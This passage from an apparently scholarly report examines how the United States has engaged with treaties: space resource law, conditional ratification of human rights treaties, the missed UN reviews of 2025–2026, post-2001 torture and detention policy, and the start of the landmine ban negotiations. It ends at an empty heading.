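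The Moon Agreement created no equivalent of the Seabed Authority. Its parties promised instead to set up an international regime when mining was "about to become feasible". Under that regime, they must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that contributed to exploration. American negotiators took the words "in place" to mean that a miner could own material after removing it. They also denied that the agreement banned mining until the regime existed.

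These assurances did not persuade critics in the United States, who expected the regime to resemble Part XI. The L5 Society, which promoted space settlement, lobbied against the agreement and hired Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer who had worked on the Law of the Sea talks, to do so. Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, also objected. Jimmy Carter never signed the agreement.

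The Soviet Union, which had resisted the common-heritage language for years, did not sign the Moon Agreement either. France and India signed but never ratified it, and China stayed out. The agreement took effect in 1984 with five parties and now has seventeen, after Saudi Arabia withdrew. The American refusal is poor evidence of exemptionalism because the United States did not ask others to accept a rule that it escaped, and every other leading space power of the time also declined to join.

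### Extraction and appropriation

The United States did ratify the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, after the Senate approved it 88 to 0. Article II prohibits "national appropriation" of outer space and celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Article I lets all states explore and use space freely. The treaty does not mention mining.

In November 2015, Congress passed and Obama signed a law that entitles American citizens to own, transport, use and sell any resources they obtain from asteroids or other bodies in space, in accordance with the country's international obligations. Like the seabed act of 1980, it disclaims any American sovereignty over the place where the resources come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws.

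Trump went further in April 2020 with an executive order on space resources. It declared that the United States does not regard space as a "global commons" and directed the secretary of state to object to any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law. Six months later the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles for civil space exploration. Signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" and agree to coordinate activities through temporary "safety zones" around their operations. About sixty countries had signed by early 2026, but China and Russia had not.

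Supporters of the American interpretation compare space mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though no state owns the water. They add that since the Apollo and Soviet Luna missions, governments have treated lunar samples as the property of whoever collected them, and that Sotheby's auctioned Soviet samples in 1993. NASA tried to build on this practice in 2020 by contracting to buy small amounts of lunar soil from private companies, in one case for a dollar.

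Critics answer that Article II forbids appropriation "by any other means", and that a government has no power to grant its citizens title. The fishing comparison also has a weakness, because lunar ice, unlike fish, stays in one place and does not replenish itself. A company that mines it has to occupy the site, and a safety zone could keep competitors away for as long as the work lasts. To address this concern, the accords require zones to be temporary and preserve free access to all areas of celestial bodies.

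The American interpretation is reasonable for material that a mission has already removed. In December 2015 the board of the International Institute of Space Law, an association of specialists, called the new statute a possible reading of the treaty and noted that the treaty does not clearly prohibit taking resources. The case is weaker for lasting, exclusive control of a site, because that would be hard to distinguish from owning the ground.

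The accords have given this interpretation more support than a statute alone could. The United States wrote most of the text with a few partners and then opened it to other countries, much as rich countries did with the money-laundering standards that Krisch described. The other countries could sign or stay out but had little chance to change the wording. Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands have signed the accords while remaining in the Moon Agreement, so they evidently consider the two compatible. A UN working group is drafting principles on space resources, due in 2027. Until governments agree on something binding, each will mostly apply its own interpretation. The Outer Space Treaty has no clause sending disputes to a court, and the United States no longer accepts the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction, so another country could not sue it there over lunar mining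 without US consent.

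## Conditions attached to human rights treaties

The United States has joined four of the main human rights treaties, but on conditions that left its own law almost unchanged. It ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, and the conventions against torture and racial discrimination in 1994. These conditions, called reservations, understandings and declarations (RUDs), owe much to a dispute in the 1950s over whether treaties could overturn American laws, especially those of the southern states.

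### The Bricker Amendment

In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may carry out a treaty through laws that would otherwise exceed its powers. This began to worry conservatives after 1945, because the UN Charter committed its members to human rights. In 1948 four Supreme Court justices suggested that the Charter counted against a California law restricting land ownership by Japanese immigrants, and a lower California court later used the Charter to strike that law down. Conservatives worried that racial segregation could be struck down next.

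Harry Truman sent the Genocide Convention to the Senate in 1949. American diplomats had helped draft it, but opponents objected to its definition of genocide, which included causing "mental harm" to members of a group with intent to destroy it. They feared that foreigners would use this wording to prosecute American officers or to accuse the United States of genocide against African Americans and Native Americans, as Bradley and Goldsmith (2000) recount in *Treaties, Human Rights, and Conditional Consent*.

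John Bricker, a Republican senator from Ohio, proposed amending the Constitution to limit treaties. The encyclopedia entry *Bricker Amendment (1952)* quotes his draft, which would have voided any treaty provision that "conflicts with this Constitution". It would also have kept treaties out of domestic law until Congress passed a statute that it had the power to pass without the treaty. President Dwight Eisenhower objected that this would make it impossible to conduct foreign policy effectively. In February 1954, a weakened version won 60 votes to 31, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Bricker Amendment* credits the narrow defeat to Lyndon Johnson, who led the Senate's Democrats, since many Republicans opposed Eisenhower on the issue.

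The Eisenhower administration had already made a large concession in 1953, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told senators that it did not intend to join the human rights treaties the UN was drafting. He repeated the promise in 1955, and a State Department circular that year ruled out using treaties to bring about "internal social changes".

Bricker wanted the Constitution to make all treaties non-self-executing. His amendment failed, but he still got much of what he wanted. Presidents sent the Senate no major new human rights treaty for more than two decades. When Jimmy Carter sent four in 1978, his State Department had drafted conditions for them, including declarations that they would be non-self-executing. The Senate has since attached such a condition, in some form, to each major human rights treaty it has approved.

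### The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers most of the rights Americans know from their Constitution, including fair trial, free speech, religion and the vote. Carter signed it in 1977, and the Senate approved it in April 1992 at the request of George H. W. Bush. According to the Global Justice Center's *U.S. Aversion to International Human Rights Treaties*, a critical account by an advocacy group, Justice Department lawyers search a treaty for protections stricter than American law, then draft a condition to neutralize each one. The main conditions on the Covenant follow this pattern.

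| Type | The Covenant's rule | The American condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation | No death sentence for a crime committed before the age of eighteen | The United States may execute anyone its own laws allow, except pregnant women |
| Reservation | States must prohibit war propaganda and incitement to hatred | No duty to restrict speech that the Constitution protects |
| Reservation | No cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment | Covers only what the Constitution already forbids |
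| Reservation | Offenders benefit if the law later reduces the penalty for their crime | The United States does not accept this rule |
| Reservation | Juvenile offenders must be kept apart from adults | Officials may treat juveniles as adults in exceptional circumstances |
| Understanding | No discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or "other status" | Allows distinctions that are rationally related to a legitimate government aim |
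| Understanding | The Covenant applies throughout a federal country | State and local governments carry it out in their own areas of authority |
| Declaration | States must give effect to the rights | The main articles are non-self-executing |

Officials gave several reasons for the declaration. They believed that, with the reservations, American law already satisfied the Covenant. They expected years of litigation over rights that resembled American ones but were worded differently, and they disagreed about which articles courts could apply directly. They also thought that any change to Americans' rights should go through the House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties.

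The Covenant did not help Michael Domingues, whom Nevada sentenced to death for two murders he committed at sixteen. The US Supreme Court then interpreted the Constitution as allowing death sentences for crimes committed at that age. Domingues argued that the Covenant forbade his sentence and that the American reservation was invalid. Nevada's supreme court rejected the argument in 1998, with two justices dissenting. The US Supreme Court asked the Clinton administration for its opinion, was advised not to hear the case, and declined it in 1999. Even if Domingues had defeated the reservation, the declaration would still have been an obstacle to his claim.

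The declaration also blocks claims based on rights that the United States accepted in full. The law professor David Sloss argued that it only prevents people from suing under the Covenant, so a criminal defendant could still rely on the treaty as a defence. Bradley and Goldsmith replied that officials had repeatedly told the Senate that such declarations would prevent judges from enforcing the treaties at all, and that courts have interpreted them that way. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court found that the Covenant did not create obligations that federal courts could enforce.

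Americans have few options outside the courts. The United States has not joined the protocol that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, the panel of independent experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. People can send the Committee evidence when it reviews the government's periodic reports, and can use its conclusions to lobby Congress, but the Committee cannot order a remedy.

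The United States stopped executing people for crimes they committed as juveniles in 2005, when the Supreme Court decided in *Roper v. Simmons* that the practice violated the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishments. The majority cited the Covenant and other treaties as confirmation of its view but did not treat them as binding.

### The Genocide Convention

The Senate did not approve the Genocide Convention until February 1986, after Senator William Proxmire had given more than 3,000 speeches in favour of it. The Senate told the president not to ratify the treaty until Congress had made genocide a federal crime, which it did in 1988. The United States ratified the treaty that November, almost forty years after the UN adopted it.

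One reservation provides that the Genocide Convention does not require or authorize anything the Constitution prohibits. An understanding limits genocide to acts committed with the "specific intent" to destroy a group in whole or in substantial part, which addresses the old worry about accusations against the United States. Another reservation requires American consent to suits at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Officials defended it as protection from frivolous or political cases.

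In June 1999, the ICJ reservation led the court to dismiss Yugoslavia's suit against the United States over NATO's bombing, because the convention did not prohibit the reservation and Yugoslavia had never objected to it. Yugoslavia had also sued nine other NATO countries, and the court dismissed the case against Spain, which had a similar reservation, at the same time. The other eight, including Britain, France and Germany, had to wait until December 2004, when the ICJ dismissed their cases on a different ground. The reservation therefore spared the United States more than five years of litigation but probably not a defeat. As with the Connally reservation, a country that the United States sued could invoke the same condition.

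### Treaties the Senate has not approved

President Carter sent the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women to the Senate in 1980. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it in 1994 and 2002, but the full Senate has never voted on it. Iran, Somalia and Sudan are among the few other countries that have not joined. The Clinton administration signed the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995, but no president has sent it to the Senate. Since Somalia joined that convention in 2015, the United States has been the only UN member that is not a party. But the United States ratified two of its protocols in 2002, one on child soldiers and one on the sale and sexual exploitation of children.

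Ignatieff cautions that these refusals do not leave American women and children without legal protection. He thinks the main effect is that advocates cannot use the treaties' standards in American courts. But they could not have done so even if the United States had ratified the treaties with its usual non-self-executing declaration.

The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities was the most promising candidate for ratification in years, because its drafters had borrowed from the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Barack Obama's administration signed it in 2009. The proposed terms of ratification would have made it non-self-executing, protected the powers of the states and declared that American law already met or exceeded its requirements. Bob Dole, a former Republican leader disabled in the Second World War, came to the Senate in a wheelchair on 4 December 2012 to support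 it. Home-schooling groups opposed it, fearing that UN experts would use its provisions on children to override parents. The Senate voted 61 to 38 in favour, five votes short of the two-thirds majority needed for approval.

Opponents rejected a treaty that would have required almost no change in the United States. As with the seabed treaty, concessions did not win over those who objected to international supervision itself. Sims observes in *The Asymmetrical Nature of the U.S. Treaty Processes* that many senators can delay, weaken or stop a treaty.

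### The dispute over conditional consent

Louis Henkin, an American authority on human rights law, gave the best-known criticism of the practice in *U.S. Ratification of Human Rights Conventions* (1995). He argued that the United States was pretending to accept international obligations while refusing any that went beyond its existing law. He thought that the non-self-executing declarations confirmed that American membership was "essentially empty", and that the practice threatened fifty years of work to make human rights standards part of international law.

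The UN Human Rights Committee had challenged such conditions in November 1994, in its General Comment 24. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reservation must not conflict with a treaty's object and purpose. Governments usually enforce this rule by objecting to one another's reservations. The Committee thought that method unsuitable for human rights treaties, because a government loses little when another government mistreats its own citizens and so has little reason to object. It claimed the power to decide which reservations were valid. It also held that a state would normally remain bound by the whole International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights if its reservation was invalid.

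On that theory, the United States could have been bound by the ban on juvenile executions despite expressly refusing it. Eleven European governments had objected to the American reservation but continued to treat the United States as a party. The American, British and French governments disputed the Committee's position.

Bradley and Goldsmith defended the American practice by arguing that treaties rest on consent. They reasoned that since a state may refuse to join a treaty altogether, it should also be free to join without accepting every article. The Vienna Convention bars a state from using domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, but a reservation prevents the obligation from arising. They also argued that an invalid reservation does not mean the state has agreed to the rule it tried to exclude.

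A state may leave a treaty if a monitoring body disregards its conditions. Trinidad and Tobago had joined the protocol that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, on condition that prisoners under sentence of death could not use it. The Committee ruled in 1999 that the condition was invalid, and the country left the protocol the next year, so other prisoners lost their right to complain too. In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission adopted a compromise, under which a state is presumed to stay bound without its invalid reservation unless it has shown that it did not intend this. The US Senate's insistence on conditions would be good evidence that the United States did not intend to be bound without them.

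Henkin's charge that the US commitments were empty is harder to answer, because it concerns what the United States accepted rather than whether it was allowed to refuse. Bradley and Goldsmith reply that Congress made genocide and torture crimes to carry out the treaties against them, and that the government had submitted eleven reports to UN monitoring bodies by July 2000, although five more were overdue. They also argue that the United States promised not to reduce its existing protections. That promise could matter if a future government tried to weaken those protections, but Americans could not use the Covenant to enforce it in court. Henkin's criticism therefore fits the Covenant much better than the treaties on genocide and torture.

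Bradley and Goldsmith also defend the conditions on practical grounds. They believe the conditions helped to reconcile senators who wanted international engagement with those who wanted to protect American sovereignty. The four ratifications between 1988 and 1994 support this view. Since then the Senate has approved none of the other main human rights treaties, with or without conditions.

### Reservations in other democracies

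Other democracies also attach conditions to human rights treaties. *The Unexceptional U.S. Human Rights RUDs* (Goldsmith, 2005) counts the conditions each country attached to its consent to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, leaving out declarations on self-execution. Britain had sixteen, the United States twelve, the Netherlands eight, Italy six and Germany four. France protected its president's emergency powers and refused the article on minority languages and cultures. Commonwealth countries treat all treaties as non-self-executing, and Australia, Canada and Britain had not made the Covenant part of their domestic law.

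Goldsmith also notes that many repressive governments ratified the Covenant without reservations. In Rwanda, the Covenant ranked above ordinary legislation during the 1994 genocide. He quotes Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who thought the careful American reservations showed how seriously the country took its obligations. This is plausible, but Goldsmith's list shows that Canada, Spain and Portugal also ratified without reservations.

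His count refutes the claim that American reservations are unique, but it gives every condition the same weight. One of Britain's sixteen conditions concerned imprisonment for breach of contract in Jersey, and another customary marriages in the Solomon Islands. The American reservation on juvenile executions, however, concerned the right to life, which the Covenant does not allow governments to suspend even in an emergency.

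Europeans can also take complaints to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind their governments. Goldsmith answers, correctly as a matter of law, that a regional court does not excuse a country from its duties under the Covenant. But a prisoner in France or Britain can still turn to the regional court when national courts fail. No international court can hear a similar complaint from an American, because the United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights.

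### The missed reviews of 2025 and 2026

The UN's Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, applies to the United States whatever conditions it attaches to treaties. Roughly every five years, each of the UN's 193 members presents its human rights record to other governments and receives their nonbinding recommendations. By 2025, every member had gone through at least three reviews and had submitted a written report before each one, according to Northeastern Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025).

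In February 2025 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Human Rights Council, which runs the reviews. The government missed the August deadline for its report, and no American delegation attended the review in Geneva on 7 November. The Council adopted a decision on "non-cooperation" and rescheduled the review for 2026. NDTV's *US fails to appear for its mandatory UN human rights review* reported that China's representative accused Washington of disrespecting the process. Israel had missed its review in January 2013 but attended one that October.

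The United States stayed away again on 10 November 2026 and became the first country to refuse a review completely. A State Department spokesperson said that it gave the Council "no credibility" and accused it of failing to condemn the worst abusers, according to ABC News (2026). CNA's *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism* (2026) reported that the government also argued that taking part would imply support for the Council. By contrast, Trump's first administration left the Council in 2018 but still attended the American review in November 2020.

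Missing the review removes one of the few occasions when American officials must answer foreign criticism in public, though it does not breach the Covenant, which has its own reporting duty. It also exposes a weakness in the process, since the Council cannot review a country that does not take part. The Council has postponed the American review until January 2027. In *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026), the International Service for Human Rights, a campaign group, called on governments to scrutinize the United States more closely. The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies want the UN's human rights chief to give an update on the United States early in 2027, which would not require American officials to attend.

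## Torture and detention after 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush's administration used legal interpretation to exempt the United States from some obligations under treaties it had already ratified, mostly through secret opinions about the meaning of particular words. The United States remained a party to the Geneva Conventions and the UN Convention against Torture, and the administration maintained that it was complying with both.

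### What the treaties require

Article 1 of the Torture Convention defines torture as intentionally inflicting severe physical or mental pain or suffering, with official involvement, for a purpose such as obtaining information. Members must make torture a crime, and Article 2 rules out war or any other emergency as a justification. Article 3 forbids sending people to countries where they would be in danger of torture. Under Article 16, each member has a weaker duty to prevent "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment" that falls short of torture, but only in "territory under its jurisdiction".

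Common Article 3 appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and covers armed conflict "not of an international character". It protects prisoners and others who are not fighting from murder, torture, cruel treatment and humiliation, and from punishment without a proper trial.

The United States ratified the Torture Convention in 1994 with conditions that became important after 2001. The texts appear in *Reservations and Declarations*, a compilation on a website about UN human rights treaties. A reservation limits Article 16 to treatment that the Fifth, Eighth or Fourteenth Amendment to the Constitution forbids. An understanding defines torture as requiring specific intent to cause severe pain or suffering. Mental suffering counts only if it is "prolonged mental harm" from one of four causes: severe physical pain or the threat of it, mind-altering drugs or similar procedures, a threat of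 imminent death, or a threat to do any of these to someone else. The main articles are non-self-executing, so Congress passed a separate law against torture committed abroad.

Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden objected to the US reservation to Article 16 of the Convention against Torture. Finland complained that other countries could not tell from a general reference to national law what the United States had accepted. In 2011 the United States made a similar complaint about Pakistan's reservations to the same convention, although Pakistan's covered more articles.

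### Prisoners outside the Geneva Conventions

On 7 February 2002, Bush told his senior officials in a memorandum, *Humane Treatment of Taliban and al Qaeda Detainees* (White House, 2002), that the Geneva Conventions did not cover the war with al-Qaeda. He reasoned that the conventions apply between "High Contracting Parties", which can only be states. He accepted that they covered the war with the Taliban, since Afghanistan had joined them, but decided that Taliban fighters were unlawful combatants and did not qualify as prisoners of war. He also denied both groups the protection of Common Article 3, because the fighting was "international in scope".

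Bush promised humane treatment anyway, but only as a matter of policy. His instruction covered the armed forces but not the CIA, and allowed exceptions to Geneva's principles for military necessity. He warned in the same memorandum that the United States would hold anyone who captured Americans responsible for treating them humanely and lawfully.

Many lawyers agreed that al-Qaeda's members were not prisoners of war, since they hid among civilians and attacked them. The decision on Common Article 3 was much harder to defend, because governments had written that article for wars against enemies that are not states. The decision also protected American officials, because violating Common Article 3 was then a federal crime. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, had advised in a January draft that setting the conventions aside would reduce the risk of prosecution.

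### The August 2002 memorandum

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel tells the rest of the executive branch what the law means. On 1 August 2002 its head, Jay Bybee, signed a memorandum for Gonzales, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (Bybee 2002), which his deputy John Yoo had largely drafted. Bybee concluded that physical pain is "severe" only if it matches the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or even death. He took this standard from laws on health benefits, which list severe pain among the symptoms of a medical emergency. But those laws treat pain as a warning that an organ may be in danger, and do not imply that pain without such a danger is mild.

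Bybee based his other limits on the words the Senate had added in 1990. He argued that because torture required specific intent, an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain was not guilty unless causing it was his precise objective. He conceded that a jury would probably infer this objective from the interrogator's knowledge. He read "prolonged mental harm" as harm lasting months or even years. In his view, an interrogator who honestly believed he would not cause such harm had a complete defence, which he could support by showing that he had consulted experts.

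Some of Bybee's argument had a reasonable basis. The convention treats torture as worse than other cruel treatment, and in 1978 the European Court of Human Rights had found that five British interrogation methods in Northern Ireland, including hooding and sleep deprivation, were inhuman but not torture. The history of the conditions the United States attached to the convention gave him less support. Ronald Reagan's administration had proposed limiting torture to "excruciating and agonizing" pain. George H. W. Bush's administration dropped those words after critics said they raised the threshold for torture, but Bybee concluded that the two versions meant much the same.

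His last two arguments had no basis in the treaty. He claimed that Congress could not apply the torture law to interrogations that the president ordered as commander in chief, but he did not address the clauses of the Constitution that let Congress make rules for the armed forces and for captures in war. He also argued that interrogators could plead necessity, meaning that they had used torture to prevent a greater harm. Yet earlier in the memorandum he had relied on Article 2 of the treaty, which rules out that defence for torture, to argue that Israel's Supreme Court could not have considered the methods of the country's security service torture, because the court allowed a necessity defence.

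Jack Goldsmith, who had defended American treaty conditions as a scholar, took over the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in 2003. He withdrew its memorandum on torture in June 2004, soon after it leaked to the press. Harold Koh told senators in 2005 that the memorandum was "perhaps the most clearly erroneous legal opinion I have ever read".

The replacement, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004), called torture "abhorrent" and rejected the comparison with organ failure. But it left out the theory of presidential power as unnecessary, without calling it wrong. A footnote said that none of the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would change, so the CIA could keep using the methods the office had approved. The department did not reject the claim about Congress until January 2009, five days before Bush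 left office.

In 2006 the US government told the UN Committee against Torture, the experts who monitor the Convention against Torture, that it still accepted the definition of torture it had ratified in 1994, regardless of what its lawyers had written since. This was formally correct, but for almost two years the lawyers' definition had determined what interrogators could do.

### Cruel treatment outside the United States

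The CIA's methods also had to comply with the ban on lesser cruelty in Article 16. In written answers to senators in January 2005, Gonzales argued that this ban did not protect foreigners held abroad. Human Rights Watch (2005) noted that the administration had never made this claim before.

In May 2005, Steven Bradbury set out the argument in a secret opinion for the CIA, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of United States Obligations Under Article 16*. He relied mainly on the words "territory under its jurisdiction", which he thought covered, at most, places where the United States acted as the government. The CIA had assured him that it did not interrogate prisoners in any such place. He also saw a "strong argument" in the American reservation, which tied Article 16 to the Constitution, because courts had held that the Fifth Amendment does not protect foreigners abroad.

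The territorial argument was defensible, because the treaty contains the territorial wording and the State Department agreed with Bradbury at the time. The argument from the reservation was weaker. Abraham Sofaer, who had presented the convention to the Senate as the State Department's legal adviser, explained in 2005 that the reservation defined which treatment was cruel, not where or to whom the ban applied.

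Bradbury added that the CIA's methods would be lawful even if Article 16 did apply. The constitutional test was whether official conduct "shocks the conscience", and he thought the programme passed because of the need to prevent attacks. He relied heavily on the CIA's account of how it treated prisoners and what it learned from them.

### What the CIA did

In December 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published a 500-page summary of its five-and-a-half-year study of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. Feinstein (2014), in *Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, told the Senate that the CIA had secretly held at least 119 people. According to The Irish Times' *US Senate Intelligence Committee torture report*, the committee found that at least 26 of them were wrongfully held. The CIA used what it called enhanced techniques on at least 39. In 2005 it had told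 Bradbury that it had held 94 prisoners and used the techniques on 28.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) reports that interrogators waterboarded Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who is accused of planning the September 11 attacks, at least 183 times. They kept some prisoners awake for up to 180 hours. Gul Rahman died, probably of hypothermia, after CIA officers left him half-naked and chained on a concrete floor in Afghanistan. The committee concluded that the techniques were not an effective way to get intelligence and that the CIA had misled the White House, Congress and the Justice Department about them.

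The CIA disputed much of this. Fortune's *Senate Torture Report Describes CIA Interrogation Program* (2014) reported that the agency disagreed with the committee on 18 of the 20 cases the study used to show that the programme had failed. John Brennan, the CIA's director, admitted mistakes but said the interrogations had helped to stop attacks and save lives. Republicans on the committee published a dissent of more than 100 pages, objecting that the study read like a case for the prosecution. The committee's staff had in fact worked from documents without interviewing the CIA officers involved.

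According to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), the study did not judge whether the programme was legal, but Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, personally concluded that the CIA had tortured prisoners. The ban on torture allows no exceptions, so it applies whether or not the programme was effective. The dispute over effectiveness does affect Bradbury's opinion, because he cited the CIA's belief that the programme had prevented another attack.

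### Congress and the Supreme Court respond

Senator John McCain, whom North Vietnam had tortured as a prisoner of war, led the first reform after the Abu Ghraib prison photographs became public. His amendment, part of the Detainee Treatment Act of December 2005, banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody, regardless of nationality or location. It defined such treatment as the 1994 reservation had, so Congress closed the territorial gap without accepting a broader standard. The act also limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual. Bush signed it but reserved his powers as commander in chief.

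The State Department's *The McCain Amendment and U.S. Obligations under Article 16*, a classified draft from February 2006, concluded that the amendment made several CIA interrogation methods illegal. Waterboarding and cramped confinement were among the methods least likely to be found lawful. Its author, Philip Zelikow, later said that the White House had tried to collect and destroy the copies.

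In June 2006, the Supreme Court ruled five to three in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that Common Article 3 applied to the war with al-Qaeda. Salim Hamdan, once Osama bin Laden's driver, had challenged the military commission that was due to try him. Common Article 3 covers conflicts that are not international, and the justices reasoned that a conflict is "international" only if it is between nations. They did not have to decide whether Hamdan could sue under the Geneva Conventions, because Congress had already required military commissions to follow the law of war. In the case of José Medellín, Texas could ignore a binding judgment because no statute required it to comply.

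The ruling exposed CIA interrogators to prosecution for war crimes. In September 2006 Bush acknowledged the secret prisons and moved the last fourteen prisoners to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. He asked Congress to protect the interrogators, and the Military Commissions Act of October provided much of that protection. It replaced the general crime of violating Common Article 3 with a list of grave breaches, backdated the change to 1997 and confirmed the president's authority to interpret the conventions. Riggs (2020) argues that the act also wrote the Justice Department's reading of "prolonged mental harm" into law, which may have made the American understanding more than an interpretation. In July 2007 the White House relied on the act in an order that let the CIA resume a smaller programme.

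Barack Obama revoked that order on 22 January 2009, his second full day in office. He closed the CIA's prisons, limited every agency to the interrogation methods in the Army manual and told officials not to rely on the Bush administration's legal opinions about interrogation. A later president could have reversed these changes, so in 2015 McCain and Feinstein put the manual's limits into a statute, which the Senate approved by 78 votes to 21. The statute also guarantees the Red Cross access to prisoners. As a candidate in 2016, Donald Trump promised to bring back waterboarding and worse methods, but he did not do so in his first term. The statute barred such methods, and his defence secretary, James Mattis, opposed them.

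The American position on Article 16 changed less. Koh, then legal adviser at the State Department, argued in a January 2013 opinion that the convention imposes some duties beyond American territory. In November 2014 the government told the UN Committee Against Torture that "territory under its jurisdiction" includes places abroad that it controls as a governmental authority, and named Guantánamo and American ships and aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Big Deal?* (2014) described the reactions as mixed. Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, warned that this definition might still leave out secret CIA prisons in other countries. The committee's *Concluding Observations* (2014) urged the United States to reconsider its conditions, particularly the phrase "prolonged mental harm", which remains in American law.

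### Prosecutions and compensation

Courts-martial convicted eleven soldiers over Abu Ghraib. A civilian court convicted David Passaro, a CIA contractor, of assaulting an Afghan prisoner who later died. No CIA officer has faced charges over the interrogation programme. Obama's attorney general, Eric Holder, promised not to prosecute anyone who had followed the Justice Department's legal advice in good faith. A prosecutor reviewed the treatment of 101 prisoners, and in 2012 the department closed the last two cases, both about deaths in custody, without charges. Department ethics investigators found that Bybee and Yoo had committed professional misconduct, but a senior official overruled that finding in 2010 and concluded that the two had shown poor judgment.

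The United States has enforced its torture law in a case that did not involve its own officials. In 2008 federal prosecutors used the law to convict the son of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, of torturing people in Liberia, and a judge sentenced him to ninety-seven years in prison.

Most victims could not get compensation in American courts either. Khaled el-Masri, a German whom the CIA had mistaken for a terrorist, lost because judges accepted that a trial would expose state secrets. The 2006 act bars many foreign prisoners from suing over their treatment. A few plaintiffs succeeded against private contractors. In 2017 the two psychologists who had designed the CIA's methods settled a suit, and in 2024 a jury awarded $42 million to three Iraqis held at Abu Ghraib. The European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia, Poland, Italy, Romania and Lithuania to compensate people they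 had helped the CIA hold or transfer. No international court could hold the United States responsible for the programme, and the International Criminal Court's investigation in Afghanistan never led to a charge against an American.

Ratified treaties did not restrain the government while it feared another attack. The CIA last used the waterboard in March 2003 and had taken nearly all of its prisoners by the end of 2004, before Congress or the Supreme Court acted. The treaties did influence the later corrections. McCain wrote his amendment in the language of Article 16, the justices relied on Common Article 3, and the methods that Bybee's office had approved are now illegal. But the corrections also depended on leaks, a free press and a senator with unusual authority on the subject, and they protected future prisoners far better than past ones.

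The old programme still has legal consequences. In August 2026 a military judge excluded Mohammed's statements to the FBI from the September 11 case. The Center for Victims of Torture welcomed the ruling in *CVT Responds as Key Evidence Derived from Torture is Excluded* (2026). Orpett argues in *9/11's Legacy of Torture* (2026) that the United States has still not confronted the law that made the programme possible.

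### Deportations and Article 3

Since 2025 the main dispute has been about Article 3 of the Convention against Torture, which bans sending people to countries where they would face torture. The United States ratified the convention on the understanding that this ban applies when torture is "more likely than not". Under 2025 guidance, the Department of Homeland Security can deport people to countries other than their own without further inquiry if the State Department trusts the receiving government's general assurance that it will not torture them. Homeland Security accepts in the guidance that it must follow the ban, but lets its officials treat such an assurance as proof that they have done so.

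A federal regulation permits such assurances. *Brief of Senators Shaheen, Durbin, Peters, et al., as Amici Curiae*, submitted to the Supreme Court in November 2026, states that earlier administrations rarely used assurances, and only for particular people and alongside other evidence. The case, *Department of Homeland Security v. D.V.D.*, is pending. On 21 August a federal judge ordered the government to take back a man it had deported to Mexico based on a Mexican assurance, according to Human Rights Watch's *Not Even Risk of Torture Deters Trump Administration Deportations* (2026).

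## Landmines and cluster munitions

The United States refused to join the treaties that ban landmines and cluster munitions, but for long periods it acted much as they require. This is almost the opposite of its record on torture, where joining the Convention against Torture did not prevent the CIA's interrogation programme.

The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person touches or comes near them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most bombs, rockets and shells that scatter smaller explosives, some of which fail to explode and then endanger civilians much as mines do.

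### Negotiating without a veto

In 1994 Bill Clinton called for the elimination of antipersonnel mines. Governments were already discussing mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In May 1996 they agreed on a protocol that restricted mines but fell far short of a ban, although more than forty states wanted one. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban.

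Austria drafted the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States ratified in April 1997. Maslen and Herby (1998), who attended the final conference in Oslo for the Red Cross, describe its rules in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. If consensus failed, two-thirds of the participants could settle an issue, and only governments that had endorsed a total ban could vote. Velin (1997) reports in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* that the South African chairman never called a vote. He judged where the majority stood, and no country could block the result alone.

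Washington had preferred the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva because Russia and China belonged to it. But that body also worked by consensus and could not agree to start talks. On 18 August 1997, two weeks before the Oslo conference opened, the United States announced that it would take part and seek changes to the treaty (Leklem, *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*).

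### The American demands

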